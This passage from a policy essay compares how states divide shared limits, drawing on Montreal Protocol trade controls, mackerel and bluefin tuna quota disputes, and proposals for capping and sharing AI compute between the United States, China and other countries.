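Governments have been trying to strengthen the system, so far without agreement. A full day of informal talks before the November 2025 meeting covered licensing, enforcement and training for officials, according to Refindustry's *The global experts focus on illegal refrigerant trade at Montreal Protocol talks* (2025). The parties then put off a decision. At a UNEP meeting in Vienna in April 2026, participants called for better data, digital tracking of shipments, stronger penalties and closer cross-border cooperation, according to Refindustry's *UNEP OzonAction Hosts Montreal Protocol Illegal Trade Dialogue* (2026). African countries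 said in July that they would submit their own proposal on strengthening the Protocol's institutions.

One obstacle is that stricter rules would burden developing countries, some of which have only a few officials to run the whole programme. The secretariat is also short of money, and its head warned in July that on current trends its cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031, leaving it unable to do its job. In November 2026 the parties again failed to agree on measures against illegal trade, even on additional optional tools for governments, and postponed the matter to 2027.

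## What happened when states disputed their fishing shares

Fishing states often reopen their shares, whereas the ozone parties had little reason to, because the total they were dividing was falling to zero. Cox, drawing on economic models of fisheries agreements, gives two conditions for shares to hold. Every state has to think its share is fair, because if states can't trade quota freely, one that thinks its share is unfair may do better by leaving. The shares also need enforcement, because a state that expects others to cheat has a reason to cheat first. The northeast Atlantic mackerel agreements broke down mainly because states disagreed about what was fair. Two bluefin tuna stocks were badly depleted while agreed shares were in place, largely because fleets caught far more than they declared.

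### Mackerel moves north-west

Mackerel spawn mostly west of the British Isles and in the Bay of Biscay, then swim north in summer to feed. Iceland caught only 363 tonnes in 2005. By 2008 it was catching 112,286 tonnes, according to *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the north Atlantic on how much to catch. The Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011, and Greenland's rose from almost nothing in 2011 to 78,581 tonnes in 2014.

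The northern waters between Norway and Greenland supplied 10 per cent of the mackerel catch in 2005 and 49 per cent in 2014. Spawning also spread, and since 2013 egg surveys summarised by WGMEGS (2025), an ICES working group, have found it as far north as Iceland and the Faroes. Scientists still debate how much of the move was due to warmer water, a larger stock or a shortage of food.

Catches are an imperfect guide to where fish live because they also depend on where governments let boats fish. The share of the catch taken in northern waters rose from 35 per cent in 2020 to 61 per cent in 2021, the year Norwegian and Faroese boats lost access to British waters, though the fish had probably not moved nearly that much.

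Iceland could fairly argue that mackerel were now feeding in its waters and that it had a right to some of the catch. The states already fishing the stock could reply that they had built their industries around it, and that Iceland was building up a catch record by ignoring their limits. They could not stop Iceland from fishing in its own zone, so they had to either give up part of their shares or let the combined catch exceed scientific advice. They mostly kept their shares, and the combined catch exceeded the advice.

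### Claims that added up to 141 per cent

The European Union, Norway and the Faroes agreed on shares for 2014 to 2020. They kept 84.4 per cent of the total for themselves and left 15.6 per cent for everyone else. But in 2018 Iceland, Greenland and Russia, which were outside the agreement, caught far more than that share. Their catch of 349,558 tonnes was equal to 63 per cent of what scientists had advised for all fleets.

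The United Kingdom then left the European Union and became a separate claimant. Norway's fisheries minister said in the government's *Norway establishes a national quota for Northeast Atlantic Mackerel for 2021* that the agreement could not continue after that. Norway raised its mackerel share from 22.5 to 35 per cent, an increase of 106,456 tonnes according to the Irish government's *Minister McConalogue calls on the EU to firmly reject Norway’s unilateral, opportunistic*. The Faroes then raised theirs from 12.6 to 19.6 per cent, as World Fishing's *Faroes and Iceland set mackerel quotas* (2021) reported. Iceland set its quota at 16.5 per cent, according to FiskerForum (2021).

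The coastal states agreed on a total of 852,284 tonnes for 2021, the amount ICES advised. The quotas they and Russia then declared added up to much more.

| 2021 | Quota (tonnes) | Part of agreed total | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 298,299 | 35.0% | 270,653 |
| Faroe Islands | 167,048 | 19.6% | 105,096 |
| Iceland | 140,627 | 16.5% | 132,109 |
| EU, UK, Russia and Greenland, plus quota carried over from 2020 | 593,129 | 69.6% | 574,798 |
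| All | 1,199,103 | 140.7% | 1,082,656 |

Carried-over quota explains some, but not most, of the excess. Norway, the Faroes and Iceland claimed a combined 71.1 per cent. If the European Union and the United Kingdom had kept the 49.3 per cent they held together before Brexit, the claims would have reached 120.4 per cent, without counting Russia or Greenland.

The Faroes caught only 63 per cent of their quota that year. A large quota can still be useful to a government that can't fill it, because it sets a higher starting point for the next negotiation.

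The same thing happened in other years, as ICES figures show. The last column uses the upper figure where the advice was a range.

| Year | Advised catch | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527,000–572,000 | 885,000 | 877,420 | 53% |
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 | 39% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 1,082,656 | 27% |
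| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |

Anyone could see most of this excess by adding up the quotas that governments published, and the fleets mostly kept within those quotas. Better inspection would have made little difference, since nearly every boat was fishing lawfully under its own country's rules.

By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to about 2.7 million tonnes, below the 3.07 million tonnes under which ICES considers the stock's ability to reproduce impaired. Fishing above the advised catch surely contributed, but fewer young fish had also been joining the stock.

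### Partial agreements on mackerel

The coastal states have found it easier to agree on a total catch than on how to divide it. In October 2024 all six (the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroes and Greenland) accepted the advised total of 576,958 tonnes for 2025. The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* reproduces the record, in which they promised to set initial quotas that would help the talks progress. The quotas they declared still added up to 132 per cent of the total.

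Smaller groups have done better at reaching agreement. Norway, the Faroes and the United Kingdom agreed on mackerel quotas in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). Iceland joined them in a new deal in December 2025, set out in the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations between the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway* (2025). The new deal gives each party a starting share, which separate bilateral deals then adjust.

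| | Starting share | Share after transfers | 2026 quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| All four | 79.45% | 79.45% | 237,564 |

The other three gave up 5.19 percentage points to the United Kingdom, presumably in large part for permission to fish in British waters. This side payment in quota let the parties settle even though they valued quota and access differently.

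The deal runs through 2028 and then continues unless a party gives twelve months' notice. A party may carry forward up to 10 per cent of its quota. It may also exceed its quota by up to 10 per cent, but must give up the same amount the next year.

Norway, the Faroes and Iceland all accepted starting shares well below what they had claimed in 2021, which suggests that those claims were partly bargaining positions. After transfers, the Faroes had slightly less than under the 2014 agreement (12 per cent, down from 12.6), but Norway and Iceland had more than before. Iceland previously had no agreed share. Europêche, which represents the European Union's fishing industry, complained that the deal rewarded inflated quotas and left too little for the Union. The complaint has some force, because the remaining 20.55 per cent has to cover the European Union, Greenland and Russia, whose fleets took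 about 29 per cent of the catch in 2024.

The four parties set the 2026 total at 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above the 174,357 that scientists advised. The higher total was one of the alternatives ICES had calculated, with a 57 per cent chance that the stock would be below the critical level in 2027, compared with 50 per cent under the advice. The European Commission (2026) explained in a letter that the Union had not agreed to the total or the shares, but had based its own quotas on the same figure to avoid putting its fleet at a disadvantage.

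Russia then gave itself 67,548 tonnes. Added to the four parties' quotas, that came to 102 per cent of the total, not counting any catch by the European Union or Greenland.

The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, the regional body for the high seas there, responded by limiting Russia's mackerel catch. From 28 August 2026, Russia may catch no more than 1,495 tonnes in international waters, half a per cent of the total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Other members' vessels may not refuel boats carrying more than that or take fish from them at sea. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Iceland also closed their ports to such boats, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

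These measures could matter a great deal, because Russian boats used to take around 90 per cent of their mackerel in international waters. But the measures started late in the summer fishing season, so 2027 will be a better test. Some governments extended the restrictions to their own ports and waters, but Norway and the Faroes did not.

Fleets were expected to catch about 400,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice the advised amount but about half the previous year's catch. The spawning stock is now estimated at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical level, according to *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), a summary by Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet. ICES therefore doubled its advice for 2027, to 352,938 tonnes. The institute puts the risk of the stock falling below the critical level in 2028 at 33 per cent, even if governments follow that advice.

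Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish mackerel industry group, said the improvement vindicated the higher 2026 catch total (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). This seems wrong, because ICES had forecast a spawning stock of about 2.73 million tonnes in 2026 with a catch of 299,010 tonnes, and only 2.78 million with no fishing. The choice of total therefore can't explain a stock of 3.2 million. Most of the difference must come from more young fish than expected or a revised estimate of the stock. Gatt's other claim, that a deal among all the coastal states remained essential, is harder to dispute.

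### Atlantic bluefin tuna and the threat of a trade ban

Bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean already had a regional body, ICCAT, and agreed national shares. The members' first mistake was to set the total too high. In 2006 ICCAT's scientists advised a catch of no more than about 15,000 tonnes. The members set 29,500 tonnes for 2007, and the scientists later estimated that fleets had taken about 61,000.

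| Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean bluefin, 2007 | Tonnes | Compared with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advised catch | 15,000 or less | – |
| Agreed total | 29,500 | about 2 times |
| Estimated catch | 61,000 | about 4 times |

Most of this excess was hidden, unlike the mackerel quotas. Governments reported a little over half of the estimated catch. The scientists estimated the rest from the number and size of the boats, what such boats usually catch, and trade records. The estimate was therefore rough, but the method alone could not explain such a large gap.

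Fattening bluefin in cages also made the catch easy to hide. Purse seiners in the Mediterranean caught the fish alive and towed them to farms, so nobody could weigh them at capture. The fish also moved too fast to count easily underwater. The paperwork that reached a buyer in Japan months later could cover more fish than the boat had declared.

In 2009 Monaco proposed banning international commercial trade in Atlantic bluefin by listing it under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). The ban would have closed off the fishery's main market, Japan. Japan indicated that it would opt out, but exporting countries would also have had to opt out before they could lawfully sell there.

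The proposal failed in March 2010, with 20 countries in favour, 68 against and 30 abstaining. But ICCAT's members had met four months earlier, knowing the vote was coming, and cut the 2010 total from a planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. They lowered it again for 2011, to 12,900 tonnes, after the immediate threat had passed.

They also tightened the controls, partly through measures that they had begun to adopt in 2006:

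- a higher minimum size, which protected fish that had not yet spawned
- a purse-seine season of about one month
- observers on purse seiners and at farms
- cuts in the number of boats, to bring fleets closer to their quotas
- catch documents for every sale and, later, underwater cameras to measure fish as they entered the cages

Reported catches fell to about 11,000 tonnes in 2010. This figure was much more credible than earlier ones because there were observers on the boats and fewer boats were fishing.

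The stock grew quickly, though scientists remain unsure exactly how large it is. ICCAT raised the total catch limit to 36,000 tonnes in 2020 and to 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025. For 2026 to 2028 the limit is about 48,400 tonnes a year, set under a procedure agreed in advance. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved Atlantic bluefin from "endangered" to "least concern".

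It is less clear how much credit the CITES proposal deserves. The timing of the cut suggests that the proposal mattered, but governments were also under heavy public pressure, and the European Union, which has the largest quota, had already begun closing its fishery early when boats overfished. It also helped that unusually many bluefin born in 2003 were reaching breeding age as the cuts took effect. The cuts might have worked more slowly in a run of poor breeding years.

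The recovery did not end disputes over shares. The European Union has held a little over half of the total, and no other member has held as much as 10 per cent. Turkey has long argued that its share is too small, and once objected and set itself a higher limit. But growth in the total made such complaints easier to deal with. A member with 5 per cent of 13,500 tonnes could catch 675 tonnes, while 4 per cent of the current 48,400 tonnes would allow it 1,936, nearly three times as much. ICCAT could therefore give a newcomer or an unhappy member more fish without taking any from the others.

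Bluefin have also returned to Norwegian waters, and in November 2026 Norway won international rule changes that make it easier for its boats to fish for them, according to ABC Nyheter's *Makrellstørje-fisket blir tilpasset norske forhold* (2026).

Cheating continued on a smaller scale. In 2018, after an investigation into fish smuggled through Spain, the European Union's police agency, Europol, estimated the illegal bluefin trade at about 2,500 tonnes a year. That was around 9 per cent of that year's catch limit, whereas catches in 2007 exceeded the limit by more than 100 per cent.

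### Southern bluefin tuna and the catch nobody declared

Southern bluefin tuna is a separate species that breeds south of Java and feeds across the southern oceans. Japan, Australia and New Zealand limited their combined catch to 11,750 tonnes from 1989, with 6,065 for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. They kept these shares when their commission began work in 1994.

According to FAO, Japan asked for a larger total catch limit starting in 1995, but the other members refused, and the limit stayed the same until 1998. Japan's scientists thought the stock was recovering, while those from Australia and New Zealand thought it was too depleted to risk a larger catch. The members had no agreed scientific advice.

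In 1998 Japan began its experimental fishing programme without the consent of Australia and New Zealand, and caught more than 1,400 tonnes on top of its usual quota. Japan argued that the extra fishing would help settle the disagreement about the stock, while the other two countries argued that the programme was essentially commercial. These positions were partly compatible, since a catch can produce both data and profit, but Japan would have kept the profit regardless of what the data showed.

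Australia and New Zealand took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea over southern bluefin tuna. In August 1999 the tribunal ordered all three states to keep their catches to the levels they had last agreed. It also ordered them to refrain from experimental fishing unless the others consented or the experimental catch counted against the state's quota. The order was provisional, to protect the stock until an arbitration panel could hear the case. In August 2000 the panel decided that it had no jurisdiction, because the three states' fisheries treaty did not let one of them force the others into binding arbitration. It also revoked the order.

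Japan thus won the legal case but did not get a larger permanent share from it. The members returned to negotiation and brought in independent scientists. South Korea joined in 2001 and Taiwan's fishing authority in 2002, each with a quota of 1,140 tonnes. For 2004 the members agreed on a total of 14,030 tonnes, which was the old total plus the two newcomers' quotas. The founders therefore gave up no fish, and the extra catch came out of the stock. In 2005 the commission's scientists recommended cutting the catch by about 5,000 tonnes.

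In 2006, reviewers reported that far more southern bluefin had been sold in Japanese markets than Japan had declared catching. They estimated the undeclared catch at about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005, an average of roughly 8,500 tonnes a year. That was more than Japan's entire quota in most of those years and about six times the experimental catch that had led to the litigation.

Japan disputed this estimate and acknowledged a much smaller excess. Estimates based on market data are open to dispute because reviewers have to estimate how many fish were sold outside the auctions, how many were sold twice and how long they had been frozen. Japan also questioned how Australia counted the fish it caught live for its farms, and a separate review could not rule out errors in that count. The undeclared catch was probably very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

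The missing catch also undermined the science, because researchers had relied heavily on how many fish Japanese boats reported catching for a given amount of fishing. If boats hid part of the catch, this measure misrepresented the stock. The three governments had spent years disputing projections based partly on incorrect data.

Japan accepted a cut in its quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for five years, starting in 2007. It also gave each of its boats a quota, required tags on the fish and restricted landings to designated ports. The commission introduced catch documents in 2010.

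| Years | Total (tonnes a year) | Estimated stock, relative to its unfished level |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1997 | 11,750 | declining, then disputed |
| 2004–2006 | 14,030, plus small quotas for non-members | very low |
| 2007–2009 | 11,810 | about 5% |
| 2010–2011 | 9,449 on average | about 5% |
| 2018–2023 | 17,647 | about 20% |
| 2024–2026 | 20,647 | about 23% |

In 2011 the members adopted the Bali Procedure, which they had agreed to use to set future catch totals, and in 2019 they replaced it with the Cape Town Procedure. The stock reached the original target of 20 per cent of its unfished size about fifteen years before the 2035 deadline, but it is still well short of a full recovery. Japan and Australia now have almost equal shares of about 35 per cent each, so Japan never regained the advantage it had before 2006.

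### Whether shares among rivals can last

A pessimistic reading of these cases is that shares last only until one state sees an advantage in taking more. The mackerel dispute fits this reading well. The 2014 agreement did not include Iceland, and it ended after the United Kingdom left the European Union. States then copied one another in raising their unilateral quotas, because a state that kept to its old share was leaving fish for its rivals.

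The two tuna recoveries show that this reading is too strong. Members of both bodies exceeded their limits for years and then accepted deep cuts, and most of the main claimants stayed in each agreement throughout. Japan accepted a penalty that halved its quota, although no court could have imposed one.

The tuna bodies, by contrast, mostly had to deal with false catch reports after their members had agreed on shares. Observers, market records and catch documents can expose false reports, but they cannot settle how much mackerel Iceland and the European Union each deserve. States have to negotiate those shares, and any agreement can look unfair within a few years if the stock moves.

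Japan was also the dominant market for both tunas, so its buyers' records could be used to check on the fleets, and losing access to it would have hurt almost every exporter. Mackerel is cheaper and sells in many countries, and several of the states claiming a share are large consumers themselves. In 2019 the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable seafood, suspended its label for northeast Atlantic mackerel, but the states continued to overfish it for years.

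A strong regional body does not guarantee that states will agree on shares. ICCAT oversaw the bluefin recovery, but its members are still deadlocked over yellowfin. Yellowfin is more widely fished, many developing coastal states want a larger share of it, and it has not had a collapse as frightening as bluefin's.

Fear of losing the fishery was probably important in both recoveries, but waiting for that fear to produce cooperation does serious harm to the stock. Southern bluefin had fallen to about a twentieth of its unfished size before the members made their deepest cuts. Mackerel states also halved their catch in 2026 only after the stock fell below its critical level, and they did not agree on everyone's share.

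Dividing the catch has been easier in the recovered tuna fisheries since then, because rising totals have let members catch more without taking fish from one another. Their shares have yet to go through a long decline. If several poor breeding years force ICCAT or the southern bluefin commission to make large cuts again, some members will have to give up catches that their fleets depend on, and their governments may dispute the shares again.

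## Whether AI limits could be divided into national shares

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on a total limit to divide. When President Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Xi used the visit to call for safeguards, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (The Business Times, 2026).

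The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports just beforehand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these reported commitments limits how much computing either country may do. For numerical limits, we have to look at researchers' proposals.

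### One ceiling for every training run

Most of these proposals would cap the size of each training run without limiting a country's total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Other proposals set the ceiling as high as 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. The lower ceiling is strict enough that developers in both countries would have to stop training new models with as much compute as some they had already released. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

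A ceiling of this kind works like a rule that no fishing boat may be longer than 20 metres. The rule applies to every fleet, so states need no baselines or shares, and existing members give up nothing when another state joins. But it does not limit the total catch, because a state can build more boats. A country bound by the 10^24 ceiling could likewise carry out a thousand permitted runs at once, or fill its data centres with copies of models it already has.

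The proposal also sets a limit on unmonitored chips that, like the first limit, is the same for everyone. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At about 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need roughly 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so a small owner could hardly train a banned model in secret.

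A common ceiling avoids an argument about shares, but it still affects the two countries differently. The country with the largest models loses the most, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead. But each country keeps its existing chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which can run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. Under a ceiling alone, the two countries would have equally large new models, but the United States could run many more copies. China might accept that for a while, but it would have reason to ask for a limit on total compute as well.

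### The nearest things to a divided total

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that capped how many advanced chips most countries could import. The default cap for these countries, known as Tier 2, was about 50,000 chips each through 2027, and a government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security. Close allies could buy freely, while China and other adversaries remained largely cut off. American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the rule was meant to concentrate the training of large models in the United States and trusted partner countries.

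The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with the caps, and turned to deals with individual governments. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, a commentary from that time, argues that such deals could serve the same purpose as the rule if they prevented China from obtaining the chips or using them remotely.

The caps were national shares in a sense, but the countries that received them had not agreed to them. The rule set no world total and no cap for the United States. The United States could impose the caps only because it had so much control over the chip supply. The rule is therefore a poor precedent for a bargain with China, which would have to consent to its own share.

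The most detailed plan for such a bargain is Plan A, the course recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish all AI research, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies would continue to train models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and part of the wealth from AI, but they would have little say in the decisions.

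Plan A therefore relies on a shared ceiling too. It includes worldwide totals for certain uses, which *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, gives in H100 chips. Consumers could use the equivalent of 100,000 H100s with a guarantee that nobody stores their queries, 100 million with a weaker guarantee and 100 billion with none. These totals limit computing by type of use and level of privacy, and they don't give each country a share.

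Even with a ceiling on models, Plan A has to account for the relative size of each economy. If the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-assisted growth to special zones that all parties monitor, evidently because the ceiling alone would not reassure the slower-growing country.

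A variant of the plan would come closer to the Montreal Protocol. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed replacing the plan's restraints on research into better algorithms with heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. If governments restricted supply that severely, someone would have to decide who got the chips.

A third approach limits the percentage of its compute that a company can spend on making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts this from 66 to 20 per cent. Each company applies the percentage to its own compute, so there is no total to divide. However, the amount the limit allows grows with the company's compute. Once the company has 3.3 times as much compute, 20 per cent is as much as 66 per cent was at the start. If compute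 doubles every six months, that takes about ten months.

### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose the two governments nevertheless decided to cap the world's AI compute at its present level, which we can call 100 units. They would first need to know who has it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put China's share at about 15 per cent. That leaves about 10 units for everyone else.

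The gap has since widened. Parrack estimates that the United States now has nine times as much compute as China. If others still have 10 units, that gives the United States 81 and China 9. The table compares these baselines with other ways of dividing the compute. Its last column shows how much faster American research would go if all else were equal and the pace rose with the square root of compute, as one recent model assumes.

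| Basis | United States | China | Others | Total | US–China ratio of compute | US–China ratio of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use, 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Past use, 2026 | 81 | 9 | 10 | 100 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Everyone halves 2025 use | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 50 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| The two leaders get equal shares | 45 | 45 | 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grace period for China | 37.5 | 25 | 10 | 72.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

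China would object most strongly to shares based on past use. It would have to accept a share one-fifth the size of the American one, or one-ninth with the later baseline, for as long as the limit lasted. It could also argue that American export controls had held down its past use, so the baseline would reward the United States for refusing to sell it chips. Equal percentage cuts would not help, because they would leave the ratio between the two shares unchanged.

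Under equal shares, the United States would have to give up 30 of its 75 units, or 36 of its current 81, while China would be allowed to triple its 2025 use. China would still have to make or buy the chips for another 30 units, and the United States could keep the two countries unequal for years by continuing to restrict exports. China would probably want a promise of supply along with its share.

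If China got the grace period that the Montreal Protocol gives developing countries, it would grow from 15 units to 25 while the United States fell to half its 2025 level. The United States could accept such terms for refrigerants because more refrigerators in China did not threaten it. It would find them much harder to accept for a technology with military uses. China might also object, because it would still be behind when its growth stopped.

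In every row, all other countries together also get at most 10 units. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cites an estimate that the European Union's planned AI centres, together with France's own, will make up perhaps 2 per cent of world compute when they open in 2027. A country such as India could reasonably argue that basing shares on past use would shut it out just as AI was becoming essential to its economy.

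The formula Canada proposed for CFCs in 1986 would give these countries much more. Suppose the United States has about 26 per cent of world output and 4 per cent of the world's people, and China has about 17 per cent of each. With a weight of 75 per cent on output and 25 per cent on population, the United States would get 20.5 of every 100 units, China 17 and everyone else 62.5. The two leading countries would lose influence to the rest of the world, so it is hard to imagine either proposing it.

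Even the baseline is open to dispute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's present share at around 11 per cent when measured by electrical power. Measuring by power gives a country with less efficient chips a larger share than measuring by computing work would, so such a country would prefer it. The parties would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counted towards the American or the Malaysian share. Fisheries bodies have the same difficulty with foreign boats in coastal waters, and the Indian Ocean states have yet to settle it.

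A more basic problem with the unit is that there is no agreed factor for converting compute into risk. The Montreal Protocol uses an agreed factor to convert tonnes of each chemical into ozone damage, but chips convert only into H100-equivalents, which measure computing power. The same 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year as algorithms and data improve. It could also reduce risk if it is used to test whether a model is safe, or may have little effect if it is used to answer customers' questions. Negotiators could give each use its own weight, but developers would then try to get their work classified under the lower weights, and the parties would need a way to check the classifications.

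### Why relative position matters more than it did for CFCs

The standard argument against restraint is that a country that stops while its rival continues will fall behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) disputes this argument, and quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The argument is against stopping alone, so a treaty that bound both countries would answer much of it. But the terms of a treaty can also let one country gain on another, even if every country obeys them.

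Political scientists call this a problem of relative gains. A simple way to write it is

value of a treaty = own gain − w × (rival's gain − own gain),

where w measures how much a state minds its rival gaining more. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to the United States and 16 to China. If w is zero, the United States values the treaty at 10 and signs. If w is 2, it values the treaty at 10 − 2 × 6 = −2 and refuses, although the treaty would leave it better off than before.

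For CFCs, w was presumably close to zero between most states. The United States wanted its chemical companies to remain competitive, but it had little reason to fear a country for having paid less to save the ozone layer. Between military rivals, w is likely to be much larger, since an advantage in AI might help one of them win a war. One rival cannot easily compensate the other with money either, because the recipient can spend it on weapons or chips.

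A large enough shared danger can still outweigh the problem. If the treaty also prevents a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 50 for each country, the gains become 60 and 66. With w at 2, the United States now values the treaty at 60 − 12 = 48. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is therefore about the size of the shared danger. Xi and Trump can both call AI risky and still disagree widely about how great the risk is.

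The country that is behind also has more to gain from a deal. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would welcome Plan A because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is sceptical, because China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else and may not believe that an eight-month lag is fatal. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This seems right, but then each country's interest in a deal rises as the other's falls, and both may want one only for a short time, when neither is confident of winning.

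Plan A would let each country destroy the other's AI chips if it was willing to lose its own in return. According to the same critique, this could favour whichever economy depended less on AI. Both countries could make the threat, but that clearly does not make it symmetrical. On the 2025 baseline, the United States would lose 75 units and China 15, though China's loss might still be worse if it had put its fewer chips to more important use.

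Relative position also affects how long a treaty can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it closes the gap. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

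That interval is the time the leader has to discover secret progress and respond. If the follower has equal compute, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's main example, the two countries gain enough to justify the monitoring only if the interval is longer than about 6.9 months, and 4.4 months is well short of that. Equal shares may therefore be the hardest to police, even though they look fairest on paper. The division that is easiest to police leaves China far behind. The model's numbers are illustrative assumptions, so the direction of this result is more useful than its size.

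The same model may provide the best argument for dividing a total at all. Gan assumes that both countries keep building chips while they pause their most advanced AI research. A cheat can then catch up faster each month, and the time needed falls from 12 months to 5.74 after two years. In his example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. A ceiling on training runs would not slow this decline, but a cap on each country's compute should slow or stop it by keeping chips from accumulating. Governments might therefore be able to avoid the argument about shares for a year or two, but not for a five-year pause like the one in Plan A.

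### Building before a baseline year

If governments expected a limit based on future use, they would have a reason to build data centres first. Suppose they announce that they will divide the 100 units according to each country's compute in 2028. The columns show what each country would receive.

| What happens before 2028 | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds more | 75.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
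| Only the United States builds, from 75 to 100 | 80.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Only China builds, from 15 to 30 | 65.2 | 26.1 | 8.7 |
| Both double | 78.9 | 15.8 | 5.3 |

Each leader gains by building if the other does not, and loses if it fails to match the other. When both double, their shares hardly change, but other countries lose nearly half of theirs. The world also has 190 units instead of 100, so meeting the agreed total would require switching off nearly half of all AI chips. The parties would more likely raise the total.

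The incentive to raise a country's baseline is stronger for AI chips than it was for CFCs or HFCs. A company that bought extra refrigerant for this purpose had to store it or sell it cheaply, whereas extra chips are useful at once. American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and nobody could tell how much of that was meant to influence a treaty.

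Negotiators could avoid the problem by choosing a year that is already over, as they did with 1986 for CFCs. Governments had production and trade records for CFCs, but much of what we know about past compute comes from outside researchers' estimates. Countries would also disagree about which year to choose. China would get 15 units with a 2025 baseline and 9 with a 2026 one. It might do better still by waiting, because Europe 2031 assumes its share will recover to about 15 per cent by 2031.

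Better records would help whichever year the parties chose. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to research on stronger models, to safety and to customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. The proposal is a first step towards slowing development, but the reports could also be used to set later quotas. Companies that expected this would have reason to overstate their use, so the auditors would have to look for exaggeration as well as concealment.

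### Passing a quota down to companies

A national share has little effect until a government turns it into limits on companies. Allowances like those the United States gave companies for CFCs could work for data centre owners, but they would be a much bigger intervention in the economy than the CFC allowances were.

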